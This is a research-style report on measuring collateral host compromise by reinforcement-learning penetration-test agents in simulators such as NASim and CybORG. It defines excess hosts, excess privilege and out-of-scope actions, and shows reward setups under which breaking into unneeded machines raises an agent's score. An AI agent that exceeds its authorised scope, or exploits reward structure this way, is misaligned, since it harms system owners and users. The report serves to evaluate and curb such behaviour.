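# Measuring collateral host compromise in simulated penetration tests

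## What a simulated penetration test is and what counts as collateral compromise

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer network, in which security assessors use real attackers' methods to look for ways past its defences. The work is slow and requires experts, so researchers have begun to automate it with reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They train and test these agents in simulated networks, and they usually report how often the agent reached its targets and how much reward it collected. An agent can score well on both measures and still cause collateral compromise, which means breaking into machines it didn't need to, taking full control when an ordinary account would have been enough, or taking down a service that people were using.

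Human testers have long had the same worry. In its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that a test may damage systems or put them out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not remove it. Testers can plan to stop just short of the action that would do harm. NIST divides a test into four phases. During planning, the parties agree on rules and goals without touching any system. During discovery, testers scan the network for machines and weaknesses, and during the attack phase they try to exploit those weaknesses. Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. The attack phase leads back to discovery because one compromised machine often opens a path to others that testers cannot reach from outside.

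### How a simulator turns a test into an episode

Simulators keep the discovery and attack phases and reduce them to a short list of moves. Hosts (computers) sit in subnets, and firewalls decide which kinds of traffic may pass between subnets. Every host has an operating system, some services (programs that answer requests over the network, such as a web server) and some local processes. Each scan reveals some of these facts. An exploit attacks a vulnerable service over the network and, if it works, gives the agent either user access, with the rights of an ordinary account, or root access, with full control of the host. Privilege escalation turns user access into root access through a vulnerable process on the host. Once the agent has access to a host, it can pivot, which means using that host to reach others that it could not reach before. The scenario marks certain hosts as sensitive, and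 the agent's goal is to compromise all the sensitive hosts.

An episode is one simulated attack, from the initial state until the agent reaches the goal or a step limit. At each step the agent picks an action, and the simulator computes the result and returns an observation and a reward. The simulator holds the complete true state of the network, including which subnets can communicate, what runs on each host and what access the agent has gained. The agent sees very little of this. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment whose observations contain only the outcome of the latest action, with one of four status flags (success, connection error, permission error, undefined error). Because the agent has to infer the network from these partial observations, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

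The reward in their environment is simple enough to write down:

$$r_t = -\text{cost}(a_t) + b_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $b_t$ is a bonus. After a successful subnet scan, the bonus is a fixed amount for each newly discovered host. After a successful privilege escalation, it is the value of the host. Otherwise it is zero. The episode return is the sum of $r_t$ over the episode, and the success rate is the share of evaluation episodes in which the agent reaches the goal.

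### NASim: one attacker and a list of targets

Simon and colleagues built their environment on NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, which they call the most widely adopted simulator for this kind of research. NASim's *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!* describes it as a lightweight tool for rapid testing that captures some salient features of a real attack but omits much of the detail. The simulator has one attacker and no defender, so nobody blocks traffic or restores a machine during the attack. An episode ends when the agent has compromised every sensitive host. NASim's *Environment* documents a separate flag for the step limit, which lets an evaluator distinguish a finished attack from one that ran out of steps.

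A small scenario from NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* is worth setting out, since it is large enough to show most kinds of excess. It has five hosts in three subnets. Host (1, 0) is a Linux server in the DMZ, the buffer zone that faces the internet. Host (2, 0) is the only server in the sensitive subnet. Hosts (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2) are user machines. The agent has to gain root on (2, 0) and (3, 2), each worth 1,000, and it has these tools:

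| Tool | Works on | Cost | Chance of success | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH exploit | SSH service, Windows | 2 | 0.6 | user |
| FTP exploit | FTP service, Linux | 1 | 0.9 | root |
| HTTP exploit | web service, any system | 3 | 1.0 | user |
| Tomcat escalation | Tomcat process, Linux | 1 | 1.0 | root |
| daclsvc escalation | daclsvc process, Windows | 1 | 1.0 | root |

Only the DMZ faces the internet, and internet traffic can reach its web service. The agent therefore has to compromise (1, 0) first with the HTTP exploit and pivot from there. If user access on (1, 0) is enough for the pivot and the firewalls let the agent attack both targets from that host, the agent needs to compromise only three hosts and can leave (3, 0) and (3, 1) alone.

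### CybORG and the CAGE challenges: attackers, defenders and users

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, adds other parties to the network. A red agent attacks, a blue agent defends, and green agents stand in for ordinary users. Most people meet it through the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), written from the organisers' side, states that the purpose is to build a blue agent that can defend the network. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022), written from a competitor's side, explains that entrants in the second challenge, CAGE 2, submitted only defenders, and that the attacker was always one of three fixed scripts. CybORG can host learning agents on either side, but a CAGE score measures only the defender's performance.

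CAGE 2 has a subnet of user machines, a subnet of enterprise servers, and an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server. Red starts each episode with root on one user machine. It discovers hosts and then their services, exploits a service, escalates to root, and uses the Impact action to disrupt the target. The exploit has a small chance of giving root immediately, and escalation always succeeds unless blue has removed red first.

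Of the three scripts, B-line and Meander attack and Sleep does nothing. B-line starts with information about the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with none and tries to gain privileged access on every host in a subnet before it moves to the next. If both attacks succeed, they disrupt the same server, but Meander also compromises hosts that B-line never touches.

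CAGE 2 comes close to counting that trail, though on the defender's account. Kiely and colleagues give blue's reward at each step as

$$r_{\text{blue}} = -\big[\,0.1\,(h - 1) + s + c + 10\,m\,\big]$$

with the symbols shortened here: $h$ counts the hosts and $s$ the servers on which red has root, $c$ is 1 if blue restored a machine at that step, and $m$ is 1 if red successfully disrupted the operational server ($c$ and $m$ are otherwise 0). The $-1$ allows for red's starting machine, from which blue can never evict it. Root on four further user machines costs blue 0.4 a step, against 10 for a single Impact, and user-level access costs it nothing. The formula has no term for which hosts red needed. There is also a plainer reason not to read host counts off this reward: Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, who debugged the CAGE 2 code, found that only certain types of exploit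 reliably triggered the penalty. The true state is the safer place to look.

Unlike NASim episodes, CAGE episodes run for a fixed number of steps (30, 50 or 100 in CAGE 2) even if the attacker has already reached its goal, so it can keep compromising hosts afterwards.

CAGE 4, the fourth challenge, is larger and has a team of blue agents. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), red starts in a contractor's network, and green users have a small chance of falling for a phishing message, which gives red access to a random host. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the benchmark by Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), describes 500-step episodes and a reward that penalizes blue for work the users lose, services they cannot reach and Impact actions that red completes. The scripted red agent moves each host through a series of states. Once it has root on a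 host in a subnet it has already scanned, it is equally likely to choose Impact or DegradeServices, which impairs the services running there. The script has no list of sensitive hosts to compromise, so anyone who wants to score a new attacker in CAGE 4 also has to supply its goal. Training an attacker for CAGE 2 has become easier because MiniCAGE, a lightweight version of the environment by Emerson and colleagues, can train red agents too.

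### The footprint and its excess parts

There is no standard vocabulary for what an attack agent does beyond its goal, so this report constructs the definitions below from quantities that a simulator can record.

The footprint of an episode is every host that the agent compromised, every access level it gained and every service it disturbed. Much of a footprint is unavoidable. An agent cannot win the five-host scenario without a foothold in the DMZ, so that foothold should not count against it. Collateral compromise is the part of the footprint that the goal did not require, and it can consist of hosts, privileges or service failures.

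Excess hosts are compromised hosts outside the minimal compromise set, a smallest set of hosts whose compromise is enough to reach the goal from the start. If there are several such sets, the comparison uses the one that best matches the episode, and finding it requires graph search. In the five-host scenario, the set is (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 2). An agent that also compromises (3, 0) before it gets to (3, 2) has one excess host.

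Excess privilege is access on a host above the lowest level that the goal requires there. Under the assumption made above, the agent needs only user access on the DMZ server. That server also runs the Tomcat process, so the agent can escalate to root on it for a cost of 1 and with no chance of failure. If it does, it has compromised only the three hosts it needed to, but it has more access than it needed on one of them. Root access on (2, 0) and (3, 2) is not excess privilege, because the scenario requires it.

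Measuring disturbed services requires a simulator that models users, so this example uses CybORG. In the CAGE 4 network, an agent whose goal is root on one server might run DegradeServices on an office machine along the way, which stops the green users who depend on that machine from doing their work. A blue agent that blocks traffic or restores a host also locks users out, so attributable disruption is the number of service failures in the episode minus the number in a matched run without the attacker.

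The phishing rule in CAGE 4 complicates the first part of the definition. When a simulated user clicks on a bad link, red can gain a host without taking any action to get it, and that host looks the same in the true state as one red broke into. An evaluator who wants the footprint to describe the agent's actions should count such hosts separately.

### Unneeded, forbidden, attempted and scanned hosts

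In these measurements, an effect is collateral if the goal did not require it or the rules did not authorise it. Often both are true. The structure of the network determines which effects the goal requires, whereas a document written before the test sets out which effects are authorised.

Suppose the rules for the five-host scenario put (3, 1) off limits because it is the finance director's laptop. An agent that breaks into (3, 0) has one excess host but has broken no rule. An agent that breaks into (3, 1) also has one excess host, but it has committed an out-of-scope action, which is an action against a system, identity or operation that the stated rules forbid. If the rules instead forbid (1, 0), the DMZ server, an agent that follows them has to give up and record a failure, because there is no other way in. An agent that ignores them can succeed in every episode with no excess hosts while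 breaching scope each time, and a count of excess hosts would not show the breach.

Failed attempts need separate treatment. The SSH exploit in this scenario fails four times in ten, and when it fails the agent's access stays as it was, so the footprint does not grow. The attempt still belongs in the log. With different luck the same agent would have had the host, and a single episode's footprint therefore understates what the agent was trying to do. Against a forbidden host the attempt is an out-of-scope action whether or not it works. (On a real network a failed exploit can also crash the service it hits. NASim has no such effect, so its failures look more harmless than they would be.)

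Scanned hosts should not count as compromised. An agent that starts out ignorant of the network has to scan before it can find (3, 2), and one subnet scan can reveal all three user machines. Counting those machines would make careful reconnaissance look reckless. But a scan can still breach the rules, so an evaluator should check scans against the stated scope. NIST, for example, cautions assessors who scan wireless networks against accidentally scanning devices that belong to neighbouring organisations.

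### How this differs from cyber collateral damage

Writers on military and legal policy use a similar term, "collateral damage", in a narrower sense. *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2016) starts from conventional warfare, where the term means unintended physical damage to civilian persons or objects, and asks whether harm to data should count too. *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2017) argues that it can. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025) reviews 74 papers and finds that definitions still differ widely. Larsson's own definition covers unintentional damage from any offensive cyber operation, whoever conducts it. All of these definitions require unintended damage, whereas a collateral compromise can be deliberate and harmless. An agent that gains root access to a machine and leaves it running perfectly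 has still compromised it, and may have chosen that machine because compromising it earned training reward. The US military's estimation procedure, as Romanosky and Goldman describe it, includes a step more like the one used here, in which planners ask whether another weapon could achieve the same objective with less collateral damage. The minimal compromise set rests on the same comparison. Real planners often cannot know the answer. When the Pentagon took down an extremist forum in 2008, for example, internet service failed in Saudi Arabia and Texas. An evaluator using a simulator can work out the answer because the true state is available.

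## What papers report now, and why success rate and return hide collateral compromise

New definitions of excess hosts and excess privilege are needed only if papers don't already report those numbers. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier work for relying on insufficient metrics, such as whether an agent solves a scenario at all or beats random action selection. In a first check of five works that train attackers in NASim, or in simulators built on it, three report more than success rate and return, but none counts the hosts that an agent compromised without needing to. The check doesn't cover CybORG papers.

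### Five works that train attackers

In *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, Schwartz (2018) built the simulator NASim and trained agents in it. Becker and colleagues added wiretapping and stolen credentials to NASim. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) introduced StochNASim, which generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode. NASimJax (Simon and colleagues, 2026) is faster and handles networks of up to 40 hosts. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) added intrusion detection, scans that return wrong results, and services that temporarily disappear.

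| Work | Simulator | Metrics for the trained attacker | Nearest thing to a footprint count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | NASim | success rate, return | none |
| Becker and colleagues | modified NASim | scenario variants solved, return, number of actions | number of actions |
| Simon and colleagues | StochNASim | return, normalised score, steps to the goal, mix of action types | mix of action types |
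| Simon and colleagues | NASimJax | success rate | none |
| Hassan and colleagues | DYNAS | return, reward per step, episode length, sensitive hosts captured | sensitive hosts captured |

Of the five works, two report nothing beyond success rate and return, three report something more, and none reports a count of unneeded hosts. The works come from a short list of leads, not a systematic search, so these shares describe only those five. Two of them also share three authors. Even if the five were a random sample, finding no such count would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 45% of all NASim papers containing one, since $1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$. None of the five uses CybORG, so the half of the claim about CybORG remains untested. The CAGE scores described earlier don't test it either, because they measure defenders.

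Of the three works that go further, DYNAS comes nearest to a host count. Hassan and colleagues report the mean number of distinct sensitive hosts on which the agent gained root. They don't report a success rate, because an episode ends when the agent chooses to stop or after 400 steps. Their main training network has 83 hosts, 39 of them sensitive. With the defences switched off, their own agent, Pen-DHRL, captured an average of 36.13 sensitive hosts per episode. This measures coverage of the targets, but none of the four metrics shows how many of the other 44 hosts the agent broke into.

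Episode length limits how many ordinary hosts the agent could have compromised. Pen-DHRL took about 103 steps per episode. If each sensitive host needed one exploit and one privilege escalation, about 72 of those steps went on sensitive hosts, which leaves about 31 for scans, failed attempts and ordinary hosts. The limit is somewhat looser than this because one exploit in that network gives root immediately. With 31 steps left, the agent can't have compromised all 44 ordinary hosts, but it could have compromised a dozen or none.

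Hassan and colleagues also argue that an agent has to be able to observe its own footprint. They use the word more narrowly than the previous section does, to mean the detection level accumulated on each host, together with the alert threshold and a multiplier for heavier monitoring. The agent can read these values during an episode, but the published results don't include them. They would measure how close the agent came to triggering a response, not how many hosts it held.

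Simon and colleagues went furthest in examining behaviour. In StochNASim, three of their agents reached the goal in about 15 to 20 steps on average, with returns between 140 and 180. The researchers then recorded 50 episodes per algorithm and compared the types of action. The agent with a transformer memory had learned not to scan. It tried one exploit after another on a host until something worked, then did the same with privilege escalations. The agent that kept a running record of everything it had observed spent much more of its time on scans and used the results to choose its exploits. Simon and colleagues conclude that similar scores can conceal very different strategies, and scores can hide collateral compromise in much the same way. But the mix of action types doesn't show how many hosts an agent compromised, because ten exploits could be ten attempts on one server or break-ins on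 ten machines.

Becker and colleagues instead give their attacker the goal of compromising as many machines as possible. The agent earns 100 for each machine it takes over completely. Every machine it can take counts toward the goal, so excess is zero by definition and the number of compromised hosts measures success. The paper compares its agents with Penbox, an automated tool that follows decision trees, on reward and number of actions, which shows whether an agent is efficient. To measure excess in the same environment, an evaluator would first have to choose a narrower goal.

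NASimJax reports its results in the least detail of the recent works. Simon and colleagues note in the limitations section that the success rate captures whether the agent completed the task but leaves out action efficiency, stealth and the quality of the attack path. This gap matters most where agents do well. On their 16-host networks, neither the training method nor the choice of training networks made a meaningful difference to the success rate. Those agents may still differ a good deal in what they did during the attack, but the results don't show whether they do.

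### Schwartz's experiments

Schwartz believed his study was the first to apply reinforcement learning to automated penetration testing, and he set out five questions. The first two were whether an agent can find an attack path when one exists, and how close to optimal that path is "as defined by the reward function". He answered the first with the success rate and the second with the return, and used the same two measures for the other three questions, which concerned larger networks, different networks and different algorithms. Later researchers reused the simulator and often its settings (StochNASim keeps the original costs and success probabilities and varies only the network size), so they probably adopted his measures from it too, though none of the later works describes this link.

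His main experiments used three networks, each with 16 hosts and five exploitable services. Two hosts in each network were sensitive and worth 10 apiece. All the others were worth nothing. Every scan and every exploit cost 1, whether it worked or not. In this early version of NASim a successful exploit compromised a host outright, with no distinction between user and root access. In all three networks the agent had to compromise at least three hosts to take both targets. The best possible return was therefore

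$$2 \times 10 - 3 \times 1 = 17,$$

for an agent that did no scanning and never had an exploit fail.

Schwartz compared three learners with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Two of the learners were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for every combination of situation and action. One of these explored by picking a random action some of the time ($\varepsilon$-greedy), and the other by favouring actions it had rarely tried (upper confidence bound, or UCB). The third learner estimated the values with a neural network. Each learner trained for two minutes on each simulated network and then made 30 evaluation runs of at most 500 steps. In the table, the first number is the share of runs solved and the second is the highest return in any of the 30 runs.

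| Network | Random | Tabular $\varepsilon$-greedy | Tabular UCB | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-site | 0.53 / −177 | 1.0 / 15 | 0.97 / 15 | 1.0 / 16 |
| Single-site | 0.97 / −49 | 0.9 / 16 | 0.97 / 17 | 1.0 / 17 |
| Standard | 0.4 / −98 | 1.0 / 16 | 0.97 / 16 | 1.0 / 16 |

On the single-site network, the random policy solved 29 of 30 runs, the same number as tabular UCB and two more than the $\varepsilon$-greedy learner. Schwartz attributes this to the network's simplicity. The 500-step limit must also have helped, because an agent choosing actions at random will usually reach both targets within that many steps.

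UCB's best return of 17 means that it solved the network in three actions, while the random policy's best return of −49 means that it needed 69 actions even in its best run. Reading the return alongside the success rate therefore shows that the random policy is slower, but not how many hosts it compromised in those 69 actions. It might have compromised only three, if its other actions were all scans and failed exploits, or all 16. The number was probably well above three, because nothing steered the policy towards the targets, but the table doesn't give it.

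### Why neither number determines the footprint

The success rate does not measure the footprint, because it depends only on the sensitive hosts. In Schwartz's networks, if the attacker must compromise three particular hosts, each of the other 13 may be compromised or untouched at the end. Up to $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different sets of compromised hosts therefore count as the same success.

The return contains more information, and in Schwartz's setting it is possible to work out precisely how much. Ordinary hosts are worth nothing and every action costs 1, so a successful episode with $K$ actions has the return

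$$G = 20 - K.$$

Only the number of actions matters. Here are four ways to get a return of 15, each of them with five actions:

| The five actions | Hosts compromised | Excess hosts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successful exploits, two scans | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Three successful exploits, two failed ones | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Four successful exploits, one scan | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Five successful exploits on five hosts | 5 | 2 | 15 |

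The agent in the last row broke into two machines unnecessarily, but it gets the same score as the careful agent in the first row, which used those two actions to look around. Evaluators who care about collateral compromise would want to treat the two agents very differently.

Each new host takes at least one action, so the return does put a ceiling on the footprint. If $F$ is the number of hosts compromised in a successful episode, then

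$$3 \le F \le \min(16,\; 20 - G).$$

An agent that earns the maximum return of 17 must have compromised exactly three hosts. At a return of 15, the footprint is between three and five hosts. At 4 or below, the return no longer limits the footprint, which could be the whole network. The return is therefore a good guide to the footprint of a nearly perfect agent but useless for a mediocre one, which is more likely to have compromised hosts it didn't need.

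Unsuccessful episodes make the relationship stranger still. Suppose that an agent gets stuck and repeats the same useless scan until the step limit. It scores −500, and it has compromised nothing. The random policy's best run scored −49 with at least three hosts compromised and perhaps many more. Ranking these two by return puts the harmless one far below the other. (Getting stuck is not a far-fetched case. Schwartz offers it as the likely reason why his $\varepsilon$-greedy learner failed some of the single-site runs.)

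DYNAS provides a real example of return and host counts pulling apart, even though the hosts in question are targets. In one experiment, Hassan and colleagues trained four agents with intrusion detection switched off and evaluated them with it switched on. On the network that they call Dynamic, the results were:

| Agent | Mean return | Sensitive hosts captured | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
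| Attention | 204.54 | 26.87 | 170.28 |
| Pen-DHRL | 200.17 | 27.80 | 134.56 |
| GNN | 91.32 | 30.59 | 356.31 |
| Invariant | 66.58 | 30.88 | 348.37 |

Ranking the agents by captures exactly reverses their ranking by return. The two agents that captured the most targets also ran for about twice as long or more, and they lost much of their reward to deductions for actions and for responses by the intrusion detection system. If return is such a poor guide to the capture of hosts that the reward explicitly values, there is little reason to trust it for hosts that the reward leaves out.

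### When compromising more raises the score

In Schwartz's networks an unneeded host always lowers the return, because it costs something and pays nothing. StochNASim has a different reward. An ordinary host is worth 5 and a sensitive host 100. A scan costs 1, and an exploit or a privilege escalation costs 3. Subnet scans earn the same kind of discovery bonus as in NASimJax. Adding an unneeded host before the last target falls (afterwards the episode is over) changes the return by

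$$\Delta G = v + d - c,$$

where $v$ is the value that the agent collects for the host, $d$ is any discovery bonus that the host leads to, and $c$ is the cost of all the actions spent on it.

With $v = 5$, one might expect any host that costs less than 5 to be a profitable extra, and that is correct as far as it goes. But a fresh host doesn't cost less than 5. Simon and colleagues describe the 5 as a reward for gaining access, yet in their reward equation the agent receives it only after a successful privilege escalation. The agent has to exploit the host first, for 3, and then escalate, for another 3. These are the cases, assuming that every action works the first time:

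| What the agent does with an unneeded host | Cost | Reward | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits it and stops at user access | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Exploits it and escalates to root | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Escalates to root where it already has user access | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Exploits, escalates, then scans the subnet and finds $n$ new hosts | 7 | $5 + nV_d$ | $nV_d - 2$ |

Here $V_d$ is the discovery bonus per host. Exploits and escalations in StochNASim succeed 90% of the time, so the expected cost of each is $3/0.9 \approx 3.33$. The change in the second row then becomes about −1.67, and the change in the third about +1.67.

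In the first two rows, two agents break into the same wrong machine. One stops there, and the other goes on to take full control. The second agent's return is 2 points higher, even though it did more that the goal didn't require, so the reward function gives a higher return for what the previous section called excess privilege. Evaluators can't count all root access as excess, however, because a subnet scan in StochNASim requires root. An agent may therefore need root on a pivot host to find the next subnet. Root is excess on a host from which the agent had nothing more to discover, for instance when it already held root on a neighbour in the same subnet.

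With discovery bonuses, an agent can increase its return by compromising a host it doesn't need. If $V_d$ is 1, the value used in NASimJax, the bonuses offset the cost of compromising the host in the last row once the scan reveals at least three new hosts. An agent can collect the bonus for each host only once, so this works for a host that opens up an unexplored part of the network, but not for a neighbouring host that reveals the same machines. A network with a large side branch that leads to no target would be a good place to look for this effect.

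Whether trained agents actually compromise these extra hosts is unknown, because the published StochNASim results include returns, steps and action types but not the number of hosts compromised.

The deductions for unnecessary compromises are also small relative to the total return. In a seven-host StochNASim network with one host in the DMZ, one in the sensitive subnet and five user machines, one of them sensitive, the agent needs only three hosts if the firewalls allow a direct route. Rooting the other four as well lowers the return by 4 points if the agent guesses the right exploit each time, and by 16 if it runs three scans on each host first (these figures again leave out failed attempts). Simon and colleagues report a mean return of 167 ± 5 for their best method on new networks. An agent that takes over the entire network can thus score within 3 to 10% of one that takes over only what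 it needs, and a reader would probably attribute the difference to training noise or a few redundant scans.

### Whether action costs already penalise waste

A serious objection is that return already includes a penalty for collateral damage. Unneeded compromises take actions, and each action reduces the reward, so an agent that maximises its return will avoid them even if nobody counts compromised hosts. The designers of these environments had something similar in mind. Schwartz describes the action cost as a stand-in for whatever the user wants to economise on, such as time, skill, money or the noise an action generates. Simon and colleagues justify the higher action cost of exploits in StochNASim partly by the risk of detection and of disrupting the system.

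In Schwartz's own networks, return does reflect collateral compromise if the agent is good enough. Ordinary hosts there give no reward and every action lowers the return by the same amount, so the shortest successful attack also compromises the fewest hosts. His neural-network agent solved all 30 single-site runs, its best return was the maximum of 17, and the standard error of its returns was only 0.24, so it can't have compromised many unneeded hosts.

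Each of those conditions can fail. StochNASim violates the condition that ordinary hosts carry no reward, with the results worked out above. When exploit costs differ, the lowest-cost attack may not be the one that compromises the fewest hosts. NASim's five-host scenario, for instance, has exploits that cost 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that exploits always work, and that an agent can either attack its target directly with an exploit that costs 3, or compromise an intermediate host for 1 and attack the target from there for another 1. The second route costs 2 in total, so it earns the higher return, and a perfectly trained agent will always choose it even though it compromises one more host.

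The reply also holds only if the agent is close to optimal. Many published agents are far from it, so what an optimal agent would avoid is weak evidence of what they did. On the 40-host networks in NASimJax, the two baseline algorithms solved about 15% and 37% of the test networks, and Simon and colleagues say that neither is a meaningful policy.

The penalty for an exploit is also the same for every host. The agent loses 3 points whether it exploits a server it needs or the finance director's laptop. A uniform penalty can make an agent more efficient overall, but it can also penalize the wrong behavior. In StochNASim, three unnecessary scans lose the agent 3 points, while exploiting and rooting an unneeded host at the first attempt loses it only 1 point on balance, so the compromise gives the higher return. Simon and colleagues set the 3-to-1 penalty ratio in NASimJax to discourage brute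 force, so they were aware that penalties affect this choice. There, too, the penalty is small relative to the reward. Each sensitive host is worth 50 points, and a 40-host network has about six of them on average. If ordinary hosts give no reward, as that environment's reward scaling implies, an unneeded host with a total penalty of 6 reduces the maximum return by roughly 2%.

A designer could raise the penalty, for example by deducting 20 points for every compromised host that isn't on the way to a target. This might well produce better-behaved agents and is worth trying as a training method. It would help less with measurement, because the return would still combine the deduction with scans, failed exploits and bonuses in a single sum. A reader given only that total would have to guess how many hosts had triggered the deduction. To apply the deduction, the designer would also need to know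 which hosts are on the way to a target, and could then count the other compromised hosts directly.

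## Recording what the agent did

An evaluator can't work out from an episode's return which hosts the agent compromised, and so has to record them while the episode runs. The scripts that come with a simulator may not do this. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4's evaluation script writes out each agent's executed actions and observations and the episode totals, but not the reward per step or the true state. Some researchers have kept finer records. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked important events to explain why two CAGE 2 defenders succeeded or failed. A list of notable events isn't enough to measure collateral compromise, because the evaluator can't tell which hosts were unnecessary until they have worked out what the goal required.

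### The logging procedure

1. Before the first action, save the random seeds of the network and of the agent's policy, and save the true state. Any host that the attacker holds at this point is its starting foothold.
2. When the agent chooses an action, save the request in readable form, with the type of action and the address of the target.
3. When the simulator has run the step, save the action that it executed and the result.
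4. Save the true state after the step, as an access level for every host: 0 for none, 1 for user and 2 for root.
5. When the episode ends, save the reason (the goal or the step limit) before anything resets the network.

A wrapper, a thin layer of code between the agent and the simulator, can do all of this. The pseudocode below needs a few small functions that differ between simulators. The `describe` function turns a request into text, and the functions whose names begin with `read_` look up values in the simulator or in the output of its step.

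```
reset(seed):
    out    = env.reset(seed)
    states = [copy(read_access(env))]       # state 0, before any action
    rows   = []
    return out

step(request):
    asked = describe(request)               # action type and target address
    out   = env.step(request)
    rows.append(asked, read_executed(env), read_result(out))
    states.append(copy(read_access(env)))   # state t, after step t
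    return out                              # the agent receives only this

summarise(states):
    for host in states[0]:
        levels        = [s[host] for s in states]
        held          = [t for t, a in enumerate(levels) if a > 0]
        first[host]   = held[0] if held else never
        highest[host] = max(levels)
        final[host]   = levels[-1]
```

In symbols, with $a_{h,t}$ for the attacker's access on host $h$ after step $t$ and $T$ for the last step, the first-compromise time, highest access and final access are

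$$\tau_h = \min\{t : a_{h,t} \ge 1\}, \qquad \max_t a_{h,t}, \qquad a_{h,T}.$$

Suppose an agent in the five-host scenario gains user access on the DMZ server at step 3 and root access at step 6, and the episode ends at step 14. Under the definitions used here, which are constructed rather than published, the server's first-compromise time is 3, and its highest and final access levels are both root.

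Three details are easy to get wrong. The action at step $t$ acts on state $t-1$, so an evaluator has to judge whether it was sensible from that state, not from state $t$. The log should hold the set of compromised hosts at each step, because a count alone doesn't show which hosts were needed. Some of Rice and colleagues' records held only a count, so they had to rerun one experiment with the true state included. Many training libraries reset an environment automatically when its episode ends, so the wrapper has to sit inside the reset layer, or it will save the next episode's opening state as this episode's last one.

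### Reading the state in NASim

NASim stores the true state in the environment's `current_state` attribute. According to NASim's *State*, the state is an array with one row per host, plus a dictionary that maps each host's address to its row. The wrapper can read it whether the agent gets full or partial observations, so an evaluator can compare both kinds of agent on the same basis.

Only four values in a host's row can change during an episode. Simon and colleagues list them for StochNASim: whether the host is compromised, whether it is reachable, whether the attacker has discovered it, and the attacker's access level. The operating system, services and processes don't change. An evaluator can therefore use NASim without modification to measure which hosts were compromised and what access the attacker gained, but can't measure damage to services.

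Because NASim has no defender, an attacker never loses a host. Final access therefore always equals highest access, and control of a host changes only once, at the first-compromise time.

The log of actions needs a little more care than the state. An agent can repeat an exploit that has already worked, to no further effect, so the log may contain more successful exploits than compromised hosts. In StochNASim the list of actions changes with every network, so action number 40 may target one host in this episode and another in the next. The wrapper therefore saves the target's address at the time of the request. When a network has fewer hosts than the maximum, the leftover action numbers do nothing and return a connection error. Some agents plan by trying out actions with NASim's `generative_step`, which computes an outcome from a given state without adding to the environment's step counter.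 A wrapper around `step` correctly leaves these actions out, since the agent only considered them.

### Reading the state in CybORG

CybORG offers two calls that look suitable for recording what the agent did, but one of them, `get_agent_state`, covers less than its description suggests. According to CAGE Challenge's *Debugging Tools*, calling it with an agent's name returns the true state of the network. However, the sample output for `red_agent_0` contains only one host, the contractor's machine on which that agent has its session (an open connection under some user account). An evaluator who logged this output would see only that agent's own position.

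The better source is `get_raw_full_true_state()`, a function of the `TrueStateTableWrapper`. According to CAGE Challenge's *Debug Wrapper*, this function returns the raw data straight from the environment. The wrapper can also print a table of the whole red team's sessions, with the host and username of each. A host is compromised when any red session is open on it. The evaluator has to infer the access level from the username, for example by treating a session under `root` as root access and one under an ordinary account as user access. CAGE Challenge's *Wrappers* warns that agents must not receive this information, so the logger should save it and pass the agent only its usual observation.

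Observations are a poor record of which hosts were compromised. After a DiscoverRemoteSystems action, the sample observation for `red_agent_0` lists the addresses the scan found alongside the one host the agent holds, so a program that counted the listed hosts would count every scanned machine as a compromise. A defender's observations are worse because they depend on alerts, which include false alarms and miss real intrusions. In CAGE 2, Emerson and colleagues found cases where the observations left out the red agent's exploits.

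Rice and colleagues measured how poorly alerts record compromise. In CAGE 4 an alert lasts one step, so some defenders flag the host and keep the flag until they have cleaned it. Against an aggressive attacker, these flags covered 34.5% of the host-steps (one host at one step) that the defenders were responsible for. The attacker was present in only 27.9% of the flagged host-steps, and the flags caught 48.0% of the host-steps in which it was present. A footprint built from these flags would miss about half of the real compromise, and most of what it included would be false alarms.

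### Requested and executed actions

In NASim and CAGE 2, an action finishes in the same step the agent takes it. In CAGE 4, an exploit takes four steps, a stealthy service scan three, and a defender's Restore, which resets a machine, five. According to the documentation, agents should wait until an action has finished, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. If an agent requests another action before the current one finishes, the simulator discards the request without an error. The agent receives an IN_PROGRESS flag, which refers to the earlier action, and a Sleep appears in the record.

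Suppose an attacker requests an exploit at each of four steps, each time against a different host, and the simulator runs the first request and drops the other three. The log's request column then shows four exploits on four hosts, while its column of executed actions shows one exploit and three Sleeps. An evaluator needs both columns to see that the attacker tried to break into four machines but had the chance to break into only one.

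Language-model agents can request a new action while an earlier one is still in progress. Rice and colleagues point to the defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, whose prompt left out the Sleep action to keep the agent active. That paper groups 499 of the agent's actions from one episode by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the agent noted that its DeployDecoy action was still in progress and requested an Analyse anyway.

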